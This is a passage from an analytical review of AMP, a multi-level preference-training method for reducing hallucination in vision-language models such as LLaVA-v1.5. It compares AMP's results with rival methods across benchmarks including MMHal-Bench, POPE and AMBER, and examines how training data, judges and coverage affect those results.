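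AMP's 7B model gives only one fewer hallucinated answer than FGAIF on MMHal-Bench, but FGAIF scores higher on all three parts of LLaVA-Bench. AMP's lead is much wider on MRHal-Bench, but that benchmark has its own problems.

Silkie starts from a different model, Qwen-VL-Chat, and gains 0.32 points over it in AMP's table but only 0.13 in its own paper, where Qwen-VL-Chat has a higher score than in AMP's table. Silkie's data also come from rankings of four responses, with every untied pair included, so it is not really a two-level method. The order of Silkie and AMP also differs between papers. *Systematic Reward Gap Optimization for Mitigating VLM Hallucinations* (2024) lists Silkie at 3.19 with a hallucination rate of 32.3%, slightly ahead of AMP's 3.17 and 35.0%.

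The training data differ too. AMP's 11,000 examples include 4,000 from Silkie's data, 4,000 that people annotated for RLHF-V, 1,000 detailed captions and 2,000 new dialogues. Changing the data alone can have an effect almost as large as AMP's. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B with plain DPO on two existing sets of pairs in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*. The model's MMHal-Bench hallucination rate was 60% with the 5,700 pairs from RLHF-V and 38% with 16,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a dataset that uses AI feedback. The second rate is within three answers of AMP's, although the average score was clearly lower (2.73 against AMP's 3.17).

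AMP's own two-level run is a better control than any rival model. Its hallucination rate was 47%, which suggests that about half of the fall from 61% to 35% would have happened without the extra levels.

### A benchmark that resembles the training data

Zhang and colleagues built MRHal-Bench and trained AMP on 2,000 multi-round dialogues of their own. GPT-4V wrote the questions for these dialogues, with instructions to ask about type, colour, number and location and to include complex questions. The benchmark's questions cover much the same topics. AMP was therefore trained on this format, while other models may not have been. RLHF-V, which was trained on 1,400 human corrections, had the highest hallucination rate in the comparison, at 52%.

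Training on the dialogues probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. AMP's two-level version lowered the cumulative rate only to 27%. If that version was trained on the same dialogues, something else must account for the further drop to 20%. Training AMP without the dialogues would show how much they matter.

### More "yes" answers on POPE

The results are less favourable on POPE, a set of questions about whether particular objects are in the image. These are the POPE results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B before and after AMP training with MEG data.

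| POPE measure | Untrained | AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Random: F1 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| Popular: F1 | 86.0 | 87.7 |
| Adversarial: F1 | 84.5 | 83.4 |
| Adversarial: accuracy | 85.5% | 83.1% |
| Overall: F1 | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| Overall: share of "yes" answers | 42.2% | 48.0% |

Half of the objects are present, so a move from 42.2% to 48.0% looks like an improvement. But a model can reach the right share of "yes" answers by making more mistakes of one kind and fewer of the other. F1 and accuracy together show which mistakes changed. Let F be the F1 score as a fraction, e the share of wrong answers, t the share of questions with a correct "yes" and f the share with a false "yes". Then

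$$t = \frac{Fe}{2(1-F)}, \qquad f = e - \big(\tfrac12 - t\big)$$

In the adversarial setting, correct "yes" answers to the 1,500 questions about objects that are present rise from about 1,190 to 1,270 (t rises from 0.395 to 0.425). False "yes" answers to the 1,500 questions about absent objects rise from about 120 to 280 (f rises from 0.040 to 0.094). Rounding in the published figures could shift each estimated count by about ten.

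AMP makes the model better at recognising objects that are there, but it also makes the model more than twice as likely to accept an absent object that would fit the scene, a serious drawback for a method meant to reduce hallucination. The 13B model's adversarial F1 also falls from 84.5 to 83.4, and its share of "yes" answers rises from 42.2% to 49.8%. With IG data, even the 7B model's overall F1 falls slightly, to 85.7.

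POPE suggests that AMP's model does not typically handle absent objects as well as the examples in AMP's paper imply. In one example, a question asks about people dressed as animals on a railway platform. The untrained model invents their costumes, while AMP's model correctly says there are no such people. One possible cause of the weaker POPE result is that AMP's automatic check ignores objects that a response adds.

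Other training data can shift the answers in the opposite direction. In *Beyond Seeing*, which compares severity-aware losses with plain DPO, the untrained model also has the highest adversarial F1, 84.18. Plain DPO raises precision from 89.92% to 90.63% but lowers recall from 79.13% to 78.07%, which reduces F1 to 83.88. The model gives about 12 fewer false "yes" answers and 16 fewer correct ones. The two severity-aware versions with valid results score 83.91 and 83.87. These differences are tiny and come from single runs, but they give no sign that the model has become better at telling present objects from absent ones.

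F1 can also reward caution, depending on which answer it counts. POPE calculates F1 for "yes" answers, so the score falls when a model misses objects. The yes/no part of AMBER calculates it on questions whose correct answer is "no". When Zhang, Mao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, its accuracy on that part fell from 90.0% to 85.1%, but its F1 rose from 86.0 to 89.5. They attribute their method's lower accuracy on this test to fewer "yes" answers.

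### Removing errors or saying less

Zhang and colleagues did not measure coverage, so their results can't show whether AMP's model mentions fewer real objects. Its LLaVA-Bench score for detailed descriptions rose from 75.9 to 89.1, which makes it unlikely that the model simply became terse. But this score reflects general quality and does not count omissions.

*Beyond Seeing* does report coverage. Before training, LLaVA-v1.5-7B mentioned 51.70% of the annotated objects in AMBER's images. The four trained versions mentioned between 49.60% and 50.40%, while the share of responses with a hallucination fell by 9 to 11 percentage points. The loss of coverage looks small next to this, but the two percentages count different things. A fairer comparison estimates the number of false mentions from AMBER's definitions:

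$$\text{false mentions} = \text{correct mentions} \times \frac{\text{CHAIR}}{1-\text{CHAIR}}$$

For every 100 annotated objects, the untrained model mentions about 51.7 correctly and adds 4.3 false ones. Plain DPO lowers these numbers to 49.9 and 2.7, removing about 1.8 correct mentions and 1.6 false ones. These are rough estimates because AMBER averages each score over images, as *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

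Random shortening would remove correct and false mentions in proportion, about 12 correct ones for each false one. Training removes roughly equal numbers of each, so it clearly targets errors, but it also loses true details. *Beyond Seeing* cautions that average scores can't establish why coverage fell. Comparing the two models' descriptions image by image would show whether the lost details were things the model had been unsure about.

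A model can hallucinate less while describing more of each scene. In *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026), a preference method called OPPO raised LLaVA-1.5's coverage from 50.1% to 59.3% and cut its AMBER hallucination rate from 40.4% to 14.9%. Estimated false mentions fell from 4.8 to 1.4 per 100 annotated objects.

Length also makes it hard to compare models by the share of responses that contain a hallucination. *SAVAA* (2026) reports these AMBER scores for three untrained models.

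| Model | CHAIR | Coverage | Responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 7.8% | 63.9% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.7% | 73.6% | 59.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 7.5% | 74.2% | 62.2% |

LLaVA-v1.5-7B has almost the same CHAIR score (7.7% in *Beyond Seeing*), but only 35.9% of its responses contain a hallucination. The newer models mention more objects, so each response has more chances to include a mistake. If each mention had an independent 7.7% chance of being false, 33% of descriptions with five mentions would contain an error, compared with 59% of those with eleven. A method that shortens descriptions can therefore lower the share of responses with a hallucination without making any individual mention more reliable.

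### How far to trust the measures

In both MMHal-Bench and MRHal-Bench, GPT-4 judges answers without the image, so it can mark a true detail as a hallucination if the written annotations omit it. AMP's automatic check also relies on a written reference. Training and testing therefore both favour answers that match a reference text, which may partly explain why AMP does better on these benchmarks than on adversarial POPE.

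Object HalBench and AMBER check descriptions against different lists of objects, and both miss some errors. Object HalBench covers only the 80 types of object in COCO's labels, according to *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026), and AMBER ignores any noun outside its own vocabulary. Neither list would catch a description that puts two bicycles on the wrong part of a motorhome. AMBER's separate yes/no questions do test relations, and can reveal a decline that an object list would miss. After the easy stage of the curriculum used by Li, Yan and colleagues, LLaVA-v1.5-7B's score for the existence of objects rose from 94.3 to 97.6, but its score for relations fell from 69.1 to 59.9.

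Whether a method appears to work can depend on the benchmark. In *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, plain DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5's AMBER hallucination rate from 40.4% to 34.5% but raised its MMHal-Bench rate from 59.2% to 65.8%. OPPO's improvement was large on AMBER but much smaller on MMHal-Bench, where the rate fell to 52.0%.

Results also depend on who runs the test. This table gives the MMHal-Bench results that five papers, including *P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), report for untrained LLaVA-v1.5-7B.

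| Source | Score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | 1.97 | 62% |
| Zhang and colleagues (AMP) | 2.01 | 61% |
| Wu and Wang | 2.11 | 54% |
| *Aligning with Your Own Voice* | 2.22 | 57% |
| *Systematic Reward Gap Optimization for Mitigating VLM Hallucinations* | 2.36 | 51% |

The highest and lowest rates for the same model differ by 11 percentage points, which is over 40% of AMP's improvement. AMP's 35% is a reduction of 26 points from a baseline of 61%, but only 16 points from a baseline of 51%.

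Some of this variation may come from the use of different judge models. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, whereas *HALMES* (2026) used GPT-4o. *HALMES* also tested on only the first 300 of AMBER's 1,004 images. On another benchmark, HallusionBench, *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* replaced GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3 to save money. Wu and Wang warn that differences in base models, preference data and training strategies make direct comparisons difficult, and differences in testing have the same effect. The most reliable comparisons are between versions trained and tested in the same way within a single paper.

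### Later results for AMP

Anyone can test AMP, because all four trained models have been in mengxizhang's *AMP* collection on Hugging Face since May 2024. Some later papers include AMP in their comparisons. One of them, *AdaViP* (2025), lists the 13B model with MEG data at 3.08 on MMHal-Bench, with a hallucination rate of 36.5%. Zhang and colleagues reported 3.23 and 34%, a difference in hallucination rate of about two answers. The *AdaViP* figures support AMP's main result and probably come from someone else's run of the model, since *AdaViP* took its comparison results from other papers.

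*Systematic Reward Gap Optimization for Mitigating VLM Hallucinations* reports a broader set of results, including some on several benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues did not use. Its method, topic-level preference rewriting (TPR), splits ten responses into individual claims, scores each claim, and builds a chosen response from the best claims and a rejected one from the worst. MMStar tests general visual ability.

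| Model (7B) | Object HalBench CHAIR_S | AMBER yes/no accuracy | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | LLaVA-Bench | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 53.6% | 73.5% | 51.0% | 59.7 | 30.3 |
| AMP, MEG data | 37.8% | 78.3% | 35.0% | 54.6 | 27.5 |
| RLAIF-V | 8.5% | 76.8% | 29.2% | 64.9 | 31.8 |
| TPR | 4.0% | 82.3% | 31.2% | 69.2 | 33.2 |

AMP reduces hallucination on all three benchmarks here, so its benefit is not limited to the tests its developers chose. But on Object HalBench, about 113 of its 300 descriptions still contain an invented object, compared with about 26 for RLAIF-V and 12 for TPR, which both train on pairs. This gap is consistent with AMP's adversarial POPE results, since both tests concern absent objects.

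The scores on the two general benchmarks fell. Zhang and colleagues had warned that preference training pulls a model towards its preference data and reduces its ability to generalise, and that the right balance was still an open problem. In their own results, however, all three parts of LLaVA-Bench improved for the 7B model. The two papers report LLaVA-Bench on different scales, so the conflict may come from how the benchmark was run. RLAIF-V and TPR improved on both general benchmarks, which suggests that hallucination can be reduced without this loss.

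These comparisons test AMP's finished models but not its central claim. No later study appears to have repeated AMP's training with both two and four preference levels while keeping the data, number of comparisons and likelihood term the same.

### Graded data and newer models

Newer models have caught up with AMP's MMHal-Bench results without added preference training. Before applying their own preference training, Zhang, Li and colleagues measured a score of 3.47 and a hallucination rate of 34.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 model, compared with 3.17 and 35% for AMP's 7B model. The judges and settings may differ, but a method that helped LLaVA-v1.5 clearly has less hallucination to correct in the newer model on this test.

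It is unclear how much even ordinary DPO helps newer models. Two studies trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the RLHF-V pairs and got very different results.

| Study and training | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER Hal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Li and colleagues: none | 3.38 | 42% | 39.1% |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues: DPO | 3.41 | 40% | 39.5% |
| Zhang, Mao and colleagues: none | 2.62 | 49% | 44.4% |
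| Zhang, Mao and colleagues: DPO | 2.53 | 52% | 22.6% |

DPO had no effect on AMBER scores in one study but halved the hallucination rate in the other. Even the untrained model's MMHal-Bench scores differ by 0.76 between the studies, more than the gap between AMP's two-level and four-level runs. The training settings probably matter a great deal, and any test of graded data on such a model would need its own two-level control.

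Tests of graded data on recent models have used small models. Blume and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on ranked video captions and saw no reduction in hallucination on ARGUS. Li, Wang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but with several rejected images that were not ranked against each other. No published study appears to have trained a model from 2025 or 2026 with more than 8 billion parameters on data with three or more ranked levels.

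Such a test could not reuse AMP's data as is, because a current model's own response might well be better than AMP's reference answer, and ranking it below that answer would train the model to give worse responses.
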